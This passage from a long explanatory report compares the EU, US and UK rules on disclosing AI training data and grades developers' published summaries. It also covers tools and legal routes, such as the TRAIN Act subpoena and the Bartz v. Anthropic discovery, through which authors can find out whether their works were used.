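The Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for publishers, film producers and musicians, argues that the template gives its members too little information to act on. It wants the Commission to abolish the 3% threshold, which an earlier draft had set at 5%. Its example is Books3, the collection of pirated books that Meta used to train its first LLaMA model. Books3 made up less than 2% of the training data (at most 85 gigabytes of about 4.7 terabytes), so Meta wouldn't have to name it if it released that model in Europe today.

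This seems to be the strongest objection. The AI Act refers only to listing the "main" collections, which gives the threshold some legal basis. But even a small dataset can contain many books, and naming it takes one line. The threshold also does little to protect secrets, since a rival can download the same public datasets.

The Alliance also expects few Danish websites to appear in the lists of domains, because developers mainly collect text in English and other major languages. That may be too pessimistic for large companies' summaries. A Danish newspaper would only have to supply more text than 900,000 other domains, most of them tiny, to get onto Larkspur's list. The concern is more convincing for small Danish sites and for start-ups that list only 1,000 domains.

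It also warns that a developer who downloads a pirate library such as LibGen in bulk, without using a crawler, might report it under "other sources", with only a vague description. The section on scraped data also covers material "otherwise compiled from online sources", so a LibGen download arguably belongs there. But if the files came through a file-sharing network rather than from a website, the developer might have no domain to list.

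Developers also have practical complaints. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that the Commission didn't explain how to measure the size of scraped content. The choice of measure can change who gets named, because a photography site with few words would rank high by file size and low by tokens. The firm also finds it unclear how much further training a provider can do before it has to update the summary.

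xAI's worry about showing rivals what to collect applies much more strongly to a list of 100,000 domains than to AB 2013. Developers could reasonably reply to rights holders that the EU already makes them reveal more about their crawls than California does. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, has defended the template as a key step towards trustworthy and transparent AI, according to Shoosmiths' *AI transparency*.

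The European Commission had said it might revise the template before enforcement began in August 2026, but it seems not to have done so. Later that month, the French version of its web page, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still offered the July 2025 text.

### The European Parliament's itemised list

The European Parliament wants to go much further. In March 2026 it adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The text that its legal affairs committee proposed, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for:

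- an itemised list of every piece of copyrighted content that a provider used for training;
- similar lists for content that a system retrieves to answer questions, along with detailed records of crawling;
- a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, to tell rights holders when a developer has used their work;
- a presumption that a developer used a work if the developer hasn't met these duties, which the developer could rebut with evidence.

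The committee also recommended improving the existing template, without specifying how.

For Larkspur, the itemised list would cover about 4.2 billion pages from its two sets of web pages alone, if an average page has 1,000 tokens. Larkspur could list the pages' addresses but not their copyright status. *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI*, from SCL, a British society of technology lawyers, says the proposal "doesn't sound entirely realistic".

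Listing everything would avoid the question of which works are under copyright. But hardly anyone could use a file with billions of entries without a search tool, and if somebody built one, the developer might as well answer questions about individual works. The proposed intermediary would be more practical for rights holders because they wouldn't have to search dozens of lists, but it would still need to know who owns which works.

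The committee asserted that information about which third-party content a developer used is not a trade secret under EU law. The claim is persuasive for a single book but less so for a complete list of the content used. The same text also tells the Commission to take trade secrets into account, so the committee may not have been entirely sure of its claim.

The presumption might change developers' behaviour more than the list would. At present, a developer that publishes a vague summary may face a fine, but the novelist still has to prove that the developer copied her book. The committee's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would have to show that it hadn't copied the book.

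### Published data records in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed at least one other public record besides the CLEAR Act's database of notices. In December 2023, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for publishing information about training data.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed requiring more disclosure in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft bill that also covers child safety, liability and data centres. According to her office's December 2025 outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, developers would have to publish a Training Data Use Record and an Inference Data Use Record. The second would cover content that a model uses when it answers questions, and developers would have to update it monthly for models that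 constantly fetch new material. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these requirements with fines.

The outline didn't specify what the records should contain, so they might have been as detailed as the European Parliament's list or as general as AB 2013's summary. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) warned that the records could conflict with trade secret protection, and that many organisations don't keep such detailed documentation.

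By March 2026 the outline no longer included the records. The new version from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn would instead give copyright owners the same kind of subpoena as the TRAIN Act. To get one, an owner would have to swear to a good-faith belief that the developer had trained on their work. This would expose far less of a developer's data, but it would only help owners who already suspected that their work had been used.

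The March draft also declares that unauthorised training on copyrighted works is not fair use. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* notes that the White House takes the opposite view in its own legislative framework and wants to leave the question to the courts. This disagreement makes the draft's prospects poor, even though Blackburn named it after the president. The draft was nearly 300 pages long, and she had not yet introduced it when Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) described it in March.

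### The UK's transparency amendments

The UK came closer to passing a detailed disclosure law. In January 2025 the House of Lords added amendments by Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and independent peer, to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. The amendments would have required AI companies to identify their crawlers and disclose what they had trained on, including the web addresses they had crawled and enough information to identify individual works, which both the blogger and the novelist could have used.

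The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the amendments. Peers voted for new versions several times in May and June, and the Commons rejected them each time. Ministers argued that they should finish consulting on copyright and AI before legislating. The Lords gave way in June 2025, and the Data (Use and Access) Act passed without a duty to disclose. The Act required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

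In that 2026 report, which Kochetkov quotes, the government dropped its earlier preference for letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. On disclosure, it promised only to work with experts on "best practice on input transparency". It acknowledged that UK law doesn't require developers to publish anything about the copyrighted works they use.

Best practice could still be useful if it specified a searchable list of domains or a way to ask about a particular work. But a developer that feared lawsuits would have little reason to follow it voluntarily. News executives were still asking for a transparency bill in October 2026.

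## How good the published summaries are

Since 2 August 2025, the EU, unlike the UK, has required developers of new models to publish a summary of their training data, but the largest developers didn't do so for most of the following year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had written by December about the data behind GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which was one to three sentences per model. OpenAI mentioned "information that is publicly available on the internet", data from partners, and material from users and trainers.

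Open Future, a European think tank, suspected that each company was waiting for another to go first, since the European Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026. It also thought they might not want to admit that they all train on much the same public web data. If that is right, their lists of domains would be nearly identical and reveal few secrets. Fear of lawsuits seems at least as likely a reason.

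Much smaller organisations have filled in the template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found four summaries by 20 January 2026, from Hugging Face, the Swiss team behind Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they argue that if small teams can do this, well-funded companies can too. Well-funded companies can do the work, but a team that used only public datasets has much less to report and less to lose by being candid.

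The large companies seem to have changed their minds because enforcement was approaching. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission gained its powers.

### How the grades work

Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which now grades summaries on a public website. The method, which the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets out in full, goes roughly like this:

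1. The researchers look for a summary with search engines and AI search tools, then by hand on the model's download page, the developer's legal pages and the technical report.
2. They divide the template into 242 small questions. Whether the developer gives its name is one question, and whether it gives a contact is another.
3. One evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second checks the scores.
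4. They multiply each score by a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much the information matters, and express the total as a percentage of the maximum.

Each summary gets two grades. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness measures whether people can find, understand and act on it. The two can differ a lot. Aleph Alpha's summary for its Kolibri-1 model scores 96% for transparency and 66% for usefulness. An A+ starts at 95%, an A at 90%, a B+ at 80%, a B at 75%, a C+ at 60%, a C at 50%, a D+ at 40% and a D at 25%, and anything lower is an F.

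The grades have some weaknesses. The evaluators assume a developer's answers are true unless the summary contradicts itself, so a complete and well-written lie would score well. They chose the weights by judgment. They report no disagreements in the original paper, but this is weak evidence that the grades are reliable, because the second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of scoring independently.

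The grades also reflect the template's gaps. Bria's summary for its 3.2 model scores 95% for usefulness, partly because the company trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little detail. Nearly every summary that gets a usefulness score for private data scores 100%. OpenAI's does too, although it names no licensors and so would be of little use to a freelance journalist whose newspaper sold its archive.

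### What the lab has found

By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The lab had graded 64 of the summaries.

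The number of summaries doubled, but the number of missing ones more than doubled, so the share of models on the lab's lists for which it could find a summary fell from about 66% in August to about 63% in December. The true share is probably lower. Some of the 80 summaries cover old Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries aren't due until August 2027. The lab's preliminary list of missing summaries also includes nothing from Alibaba or Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers, although the lab has no summary from either. Google has the most models on that list, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six, and OpenAI and IBM with four each.

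The percentage scores below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. The last two columns give usefulness scores for the parts of the template that matter most to people whose work was on the web.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness | Public datasets | Crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | 97 | 97 | 100 | Not applicable |
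| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | 86 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | 81 | 85 | 100 | Not applicable |
| MiniMax, M3 | 70 | 53 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 47 | 7 | 24 |
| Tencent, Hy3 | 65 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 53 | 0 | 39 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 58 | 49 | 44 | 24 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 57 | 51 | 0 | 39 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 54 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
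| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | 54 | 44 | 0 | 39 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 53 | 48 | 44 | 24 |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 43 | 41 | 44 | 0 |

Developers that publish their training data score highest, as expected, since they have already disclosed it. Of the 64 graded summaries, 44 score below 60% for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Those six companies score so closely that different weights might change their order. Apart from DeepSeek, the Chinese companies do about as well as the American ones, though in August the lab had found only MiniMax's summary.

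Commercial companies can publish more useful summaries than these. The summaries for Adobe's Firefly and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 both get full marks for usefulness on crawled data, where none of the six companies gets more than 51% for any model.

### What the large developers leave out

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a useful example for following the lab's complaints. It is seven pages long, follows the template's order and has an entry in almost every field. It gets one of the better transparency grades among large developers.

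The most serious omission is the list of domains. The template calls for the top 10% of the domains a developer crawled, but OpenAI gives only kinds of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and "community and general-interest sites". A member of the little-known chemistry forum couldn't tell from that whether OpenAI had crawled the forum. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary gave no domains that could help show whether it had.

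For public datasets, OpenAI writes only that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl". Common Crawl has published more than a hundred separate crawls, each with its own label and a searchable index of web addresses. If the plum cake blogger knew which ones OpenAI had used, she could look up her blog in a few minutes and learn whether OpenAI had collected her pages, though not whether its filters had then removed them. The AI Accountability Lab reports that most providers that mention Common Crawl leave out the version. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Common Crawl is the only dataset Anthropic names.

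Some providers don't identify their crawlers either, so website owners can't block those crawlers in robots.txt. The lab gives Mistral as an example. OpenAI does name its crawler, GPTBot, but it gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI didn't exist until December 2015, and it announced GPTBot in August 2023. The summary doesn't make clear whether someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to when the pages were published.

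Vague wording is a problem throughout the summaries. OpenAI writes that, depending on users' settings, it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra". Its measures against illegal content "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching" and classifiers. The lab found that Microsoft uses "may" in the same way, and that Anthropic writes that "some data was collected up to" a certain date. Such wording makes sense in a policy about future models, but a summary describes a model the developer has already trained, so the developer knows whether it used a filter.

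OpenAI ticked "Other", rather than "yes" or "no", when asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders. It explained that its partnerships "may include" access to archives. This is odd because the company has publicly announced deals with several news publishers.

An answer can also fail to address the question. Microsoft published its Phi-4 model with a file that resembles the template, and the lab graded the file F for usefulness. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

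Readers often can't tell which models a summary covers. Google has published a single document for a family of Gemini models, even though it trained them differently. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* notes that OpenAI published a summary for Luna but apparently none for Sol or Terra, the other two models in the series. If OpenAI built Sol by modifying Luna, it might not have to publish a separate summary for Sol, but outsiders can't tell whether it built Sol that way. Someone who opted out between two releases needs to know which release used her work. Anthropic and Mistral write separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways.

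In August, the summaries also omitted every data source at issue in a lawsuit over AI training. xAI's summary for Grok described no measures against child sexual abuse material, although the template includes a question about how the developer removed illegal content.

The summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI links to its summaries from a general help page on the AI Act, and the researchers found several companies' pages more or less by accident. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* describes collecting them from PDFs, a text file on Hugging Face and an interactive page whose contents had to be extracted from its source code. There is no central register. The lab has suggested that the AI Office host one, which would be cheap and would also show which companies hadn't filed.

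Some of the vagueness comes from the template. Maynard points out that it puts SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion weights, in the same size range as Gemini 3 Pro. It is at least debatable whether developers must say which version of Common Crawl they used. Leaving out the lists of domains is much harder to defend, because the Commission explicitly asked for them.

OpenAI's summary does contain some information that contributors can use. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply opt-outs aimed at GPTBot to both its own crawl and public web datasets. If the blogger had blocked GPTBot but forgotten Common Crawl's crawler, her recipes might still have stayed out of the training data. OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, and says it uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude.

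### The statements in California

California's AB 2013 took effect seven months before the EU could enforce its own rules, so several large developers published their first documents under the California law. These are even vaguer, which the law's wording allows. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's document as a list of categories: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Copyright owners can't learn from it whether OpenAI used their work. xAI's document also gives only broad categories.

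Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that the headings and bold-labelled bullet points in Anthropic's statement look like the work of the company's own chatbot, and that neither Anthropic nor its peers seem to take the law seriously. Style is weak evidence of who wrote a document, and a chatbot can state facts accurately. It would matter more if nobody who knew the data had checked the statement, but readers can't tell whether anyone did.

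Orr objects more broadly that even a precise list of contents wouldn't explain why a developer chose them. Crawlers, for instance, can't fetch everything, and developers don't reveal how theirs decide which pages to collect first. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. This matters to a researcher studying whose writing shapes a model, but the novelist's problem is simpler, and a precise list would solve most of it.

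### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, also shows the decline in openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, 20 of which concern data. Several cover the five largest sources of a given kind, such as public datasets or licensed archives. One covers how the company pays the people who produce its data, where they live and what protections they have, information that the EU template leaves out.

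The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 points each. Some of the fall in the average may be due to changes in the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

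A point on the Index doesn't necessarily mean much to a contributor. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a 0 for disclosing how it acquires data, based on a sentence that lists public information, partners' information, and information from users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a 1 for a passage that adds labelling services, paid contractors, internally generated data and a web crawler. Anthropic's answer is better, but neither would help anyone find out whether a particular book is in the training data.

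IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the Index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was also near the top. Yet the Dublin lab lists EU summaries as missing for four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's models. IBM evidently has the information, since it submitted its own detailed report to the Index.

### How developers have replied

Developers have said little in defence of their summaries. When Euractiv, a news site that covers EU politics, asked in January 2026 why there were no summaries, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral didn't respond.

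The researchers also invited the four organisations that had published summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had accepted by the time the researchers finished the paper. The team agreed with the criticisms and planned to take them into account in its next summary. That summary, for Apertus 1.5, scored 86% for transparency, down from 90%, because it lost marks in the section on crawled data.

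### What regulators can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Martino Lena worries that the office has to rely on developers' own definitions of terms such as "safe". This is less of a problem for summaries, because the Commission wrote the template and can compare each answer with it.

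Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the regulators had contacted developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. She didn't name the developers.

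A company that ignores a request gets another one and can then be fined for not answering. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a bad summary.

But that threat matters only if the Commission acts on it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In early December the Dublin lab still described the office as investigating. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, also mentions new tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. A complaint may be the most practical step for contributors, because they can point out that a summary lists no domains without having to prove that the developer used their work.

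California's law is much weaker. As Shen and colleagues point out, AB 2013 doesn't assign any agency to enforce it, so enforcement will probably fall to the attorney general under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each missing summary as one violation, a developer missing twenty summaries would owe at most $50,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each affected customer as a separate violation.

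Private individuals can sue under the same law, but only if they have lost money. The novelist would have to show that the developer's failure to disclose caused her loss, not its copying of her book. Even then, she could get only a court order or her money back, so a copyright claim would usually be worth more. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law, since an honest summary could expose it to much bigger copyright or privacy claims. Their reasoning holds in California but is weaker in the EU, where the fine could be as large as many copyright settlements.

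### The comparison with food labels

Supporters of disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues also think the comparison is apt, but because the US has enforced its food labels badly. Two federal agencies share most of the work and define some claims differently. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both agencies later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

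Consumers can't sue under the federal food labelling law, but competitors can sue under a separate law on false advertising. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained very little of either. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the case go ahead, though a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. AI developers are unlikely to sue each other over vague summaries, because doing so would invite questions about their own.

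AI training data summaries are also harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can test a carton of juice, but a regulator has to see the developer's records to check how much of a model's training data came from health forums, because nobody can measure that from the finished model. The EU at least has one responsible office, a standard form and large fines, all of which California lacks. Shen and colleagues add that California's earlier rules on privacy notices had no standard format either, and that critics called the resulting notices "functionally useless".

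### A checklist for judging a summary

A contributor or journalist can judge most summaries in about ten minutes using these questions. They are based partly on the AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations*, and the first is the one large developers most often fail.

1. Does the developer list the domains it crawled by name? Kinds of website don't count.
2. Does it name its public datasets, with a version or date for each and a link?
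3. Does it give the name of every crawler, as a website owner would write it in robots.txt, and do the dates of collection fit that crawler's history?
4. Does it state what it did with this model? Count how often "may", "some" and "such as" appear where a fact should be.
5. Is it clear which models the summary covers, and did the developer publish it by the day of release?
6. Where a section doesn't apply, does the developer say so, or is the space just blank?
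7. Does it explain whether it applied opt-outs to datasets that other people collected, and to copies older than the opt-out?
8. Are earlier versions still available, with the changes marked?
9. Is there a contact who deals with questions about training data, or only the company's postal address?

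## Getting an answer about a particular work

Even if a developer names a contact for questions about training data, the contact may not reply. The GDPR gives people a right to ask about their personal data, but authors have no similar general right to ask about a book. They can search published datasets for free. A bill in the US Congress would let authors demand an answer, and some lawmakers want courts to presume that a work was used unless the developer proves otherwise. The most expensive option is to sue and ask the court to let an expert search the developer's data.

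### Searching a published dataset

Reading through 5 trillion tokens to find one sentence would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine that researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 released in 2024, uses an index called a suffix array instead. The index lists every position in the dataset, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All the places where a particular phrase begins are therefore next to each other in the list. Suppose the plum cake blogger searches for "the plums will sink if you hurry":

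1. The program goes to the middle of the list and compares the text there with her phrase.
2. If her phrase belongs earlier in the order, the program ignores the second half of the list. If it belongs later, the program ignores the first half.
3. It keeps halving the list until it finds the first match, then finds the last match in the same way.
4. It counts the entries from the first match to the last, and uses them to look up the documents.

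The index needs about seven bytes per token, so Larkspur, the imaginary developer with 5 trillion tokens, could store one in 35 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. A search halves the list of 5 trillion entries until one is left, which takes 43 steps and well under a second. After building the index, Larkspur could search for any sentence the blogger sent at almost no cost.

OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in 2025, finds long, unusual stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. This is useful to a writer who recognises her own phrasing in an answer. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, since many others may contain the same words.

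Both tools find only exact matches, so a single scanning error in a long passage would prevent a match. A novelist should therefore search for several short, distinctive sentences instead of a whole paragraph, and take them from the middle of the book, since reviewers often quote the opening.

The search pages for pirated books let people search by title and author, but not by text. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner extracted ISBNs from the files in Books3 and used these numbers, which identify published books, to look up the titles. The Atlantic then published a page where authors could search about 183,000 of them. Its later page for LibGen covers millions of books. The Washington Post published a similar tool for the websites in C4, so the blogger could have looked up her blog by its address.

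A match doesn't show that a particular model learned from the novel. To show that, the author also needs evidence that the developer downloaded the collection, that the downloaded copy included her book, that the book wasn't filtered out, and that the developer trained that model on it. For Books3 and the first LLaMA model, Meta's paper supplied most of this evidence. For most closed models, nobody outside the company has it, though statistical tests on the model may help. Finding no match doesn't rule out that the developer used the book, because it may have got it somewhere else.

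### The TRAIN Act's subpoena

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence. In the US, a copyright owner would normally have to sue before she could get one for a developer's training records. The TRAIN Act, or in full the US Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), would let her get one without suing:

1. She sends the clerk of any federal district court a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration. In it she states that she believes in good faith that the developer trained on her work, and that she will use the records only to protect her rights.
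2. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk signs the subpoena. No judge considers whether her belief is reasonable.
3. The developer must promptly give her copies of her works that it trained on, or records that identify them with certainty.
4. If it doesn't comply, a court will presume that it copied the work, unless it proves otherwise.

The bill covers anyone who owns an exclusive right under copyright, whether or not they have registered the work. It also covers "beneficial" owners, who typically include authors who transferred their copyright in return for royalties. The novelist and the blogger would qualify. The woman on the health forum would too if she kept the copyright in her post, but she would have to swear under her own name that she wrote it. An annotator who had signed away her copyright would not qualify.

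The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to reveal where it got a work or when. The novelist might learn that Larkspur had trained on her book but not whether it had bought or pirated the copy. If Larkspur sent her the file, she might find a pirate site's name on the first page. But the bill doesn't make clear whether she or Larkspur would choose between sending copies and sending records. Adding the source and date to the list of required records would fix this.

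She would also have to keep what she received confidential. This would protect a legitimate secret by stopping authors from pooling their answers to reconstruct a developer's whole collection of books. But it would also make it harder for authors with the same claim to find each other and sue together. The rule, read literally, would also stop her from showing the records to her own lawyer without permission.

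Senator Peter Welch first introduced the bill in November 2024 and reintroduced it in July 2025 with senators from both parties. It was introduced in the House in January 2026 (Robertson, 2026, *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House*) and was still in committee in mid-2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

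Publishers Weekly (2025) compares the procedure to one used against internet piracy, in which copyright owners can get a court clerk to order an internet company to identify an alleged infringer. Chen, in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls the low threshold the bill's central feature. Developers have reason to worry about it because the bill doesn't limit the number of works in a request. A large publisher could ask about 100,000 titles at once. A court could penalise requests made in bad faith, but answering a request based on an honest mistake would take the developer just as much work.

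Other critics think the bill is too weak. The law firm AGG's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle* calls the bill's teeth "quite dull", because a developer that ignored a subpoena would face only a presumption that it had copied the work. This criticism seems to overlook the bill's use of the ordinary federal rules on subpoenas. Under those rules, a court can hold someone who disobeys in contempt.

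AGG also raises the familiar objection that the training may be fair use, in which case an answer wouldn't prove infringement.

### Presuming that a developer used a work

The European Parliament isn't alone in wanting to shift the burden of proof to developers. The main proposals differ in what would trigger a presumption that a developer used a work:

| Proposal | What triggers the presumption |
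|---|---|
| The TRAIN Act | The developer doesn't comply with a subpoena about the work |
| The European Parliament's 2026 resolution | The developer hasn't met its transparency duties |
| A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 | Some evidence, such as a model's output, makes the use plausible |

A developer could easily rebut some claims that it trained on a particular work. If it finished training the model in March and a novel came out in June, it only has to prove those dates, unless an earlier draft was online. If the model can recite one famous line, the developer might point to reviews that quote it. In other cases, the developer would have to search all its training data for the novel and show that the data it searched was the data it trained on. A complete provenance record, with a hash deposited before training, would make that much easier.

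A developer that had destroyed its data could hardly prove that. This is probably the best argument for a presumption, which would make deleting the data a legal risk instead of a protection.

The main objection is that small developers would suffer most. Larkspur can afford engineers to search its data and lawyers to present the results. A start-up with ten employees might pay to settle a claim about a book it had never used, because proving that would cost more.

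How serious this problem is depends on what triggers the presumption. Under the TRAIN Act, a start-up could avoid it by answering the subpoena, and if it had trained only on a public dataset, it might be able to use an existing index. The French proposal would be harder on small companies, because a suspicious output could trigger the presumption even if the start-up had answered every question honestly. A start-up that built on another company's model would be in the worst position, since it couldn't search data it had never seen. It would be fairer to make each company answer only for the data it used itself, as the EU does with public summaries.

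### Inspecting data in a lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. Training data is too large and sensitive to hand over like ordinary documents, so the parties usually agree on rules for inspecting it, which the court makes binding in an order.

In September 2024, the writers suing OpenAI in San Francisco agreed on such rules with the company. OpenAI would make its training data available in a secure room, on a computer with no internet access. The writers' lawyers and experts had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the data.

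In their New York case against OpenAI, The New York Times and the Daily News searched the company's data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024, after the newspapers' experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the original folder names and structure, so the newspapers couldn't use the results to show where their articles had gone. Their lawyers had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied losing evidence and blamed a system change that the newspapers had requested. The incident shows the risk of keeping search results on a computer that the other side controls.

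Experts also can't search a dataset they don't know about. In a case against Google, the plaintiffs chose which datasets to request from internal descriptions Google had given them. They later complained that the descriptions covered only part of the data Google had used, and that they had learned of other datasets when questioning a witness.

Confidential inspection lets developers answer questions about particular works without publishing their most valuable information. An expert may learn which sources a developer used and in what proportions, but may use that knowledge only in the lawsuit. Private posts and conversations in the data don't become public either.

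The main benefit for the plaintiffs is that they can search the data themselves instead of relying on the developer's description of it. Inspection orders also typically bar the developer from reading the experts' notes, which could reveal the plaintiffs' strategy. But contributors outside the case usually learn very little, because the results stay confidential unless they come out in a ruling or at trial.

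### How Bartz v. Anthropic began

*Bartz v. Anthropic* led to an unusually public answer. In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on pirated books. Their complaint focused on Books3, part of a public dataset Anthropic had acknowledged using.

They didn't yet know about two much larger collections. In Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the lawyers for the authors and publishers write that Anthropic "vigorously resisted" giving evidence about the extent of its piracy, and disclosed the collections just before both sides filed important arguments in March 2025. The lawyers had an interest in making their work sound difficult, but the court's rulings confirm that Anthropic downloaded at least five million books from LibGen in 2021 and at least two million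 from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi, in 2022.

Most of the evidence came from documents and witnesses. By the time the case settled, Anthropic had produced more than two million pages, as well as internal Slack messages. The parties had questioned witnesses, including the people who had downloaded the collections, in 20 sessions. They had also agreed on rules for inspecting training data and source code.

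The fair use ruling of June 2025 left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. In July the same judge, William Alsup, let the three writers represent everyone with a similar claim over LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic sought to appeal, arguing that this put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle regardless of the merits of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). With damages of $750 to $150,000 for each of the 482,460 works eventually included, Anthropic could have owed from about $360 million to $72 billion. The two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August, before the appeal court had decided whether to hear the case.

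### How the lawyers made the list of works

Anthropic had no list of the people whose books it had downloaded, and cited this as a reason not to allow a class action. The authors' lawyers and their experts therefore made one by matching the pirate libraries' catalogues with commercial book data and US copyright registrations. To get onto the list, a book had to:

- be in the version of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded;
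- have an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent;
- have a US copyright registration from within five years of publication;
- have been registered before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication.

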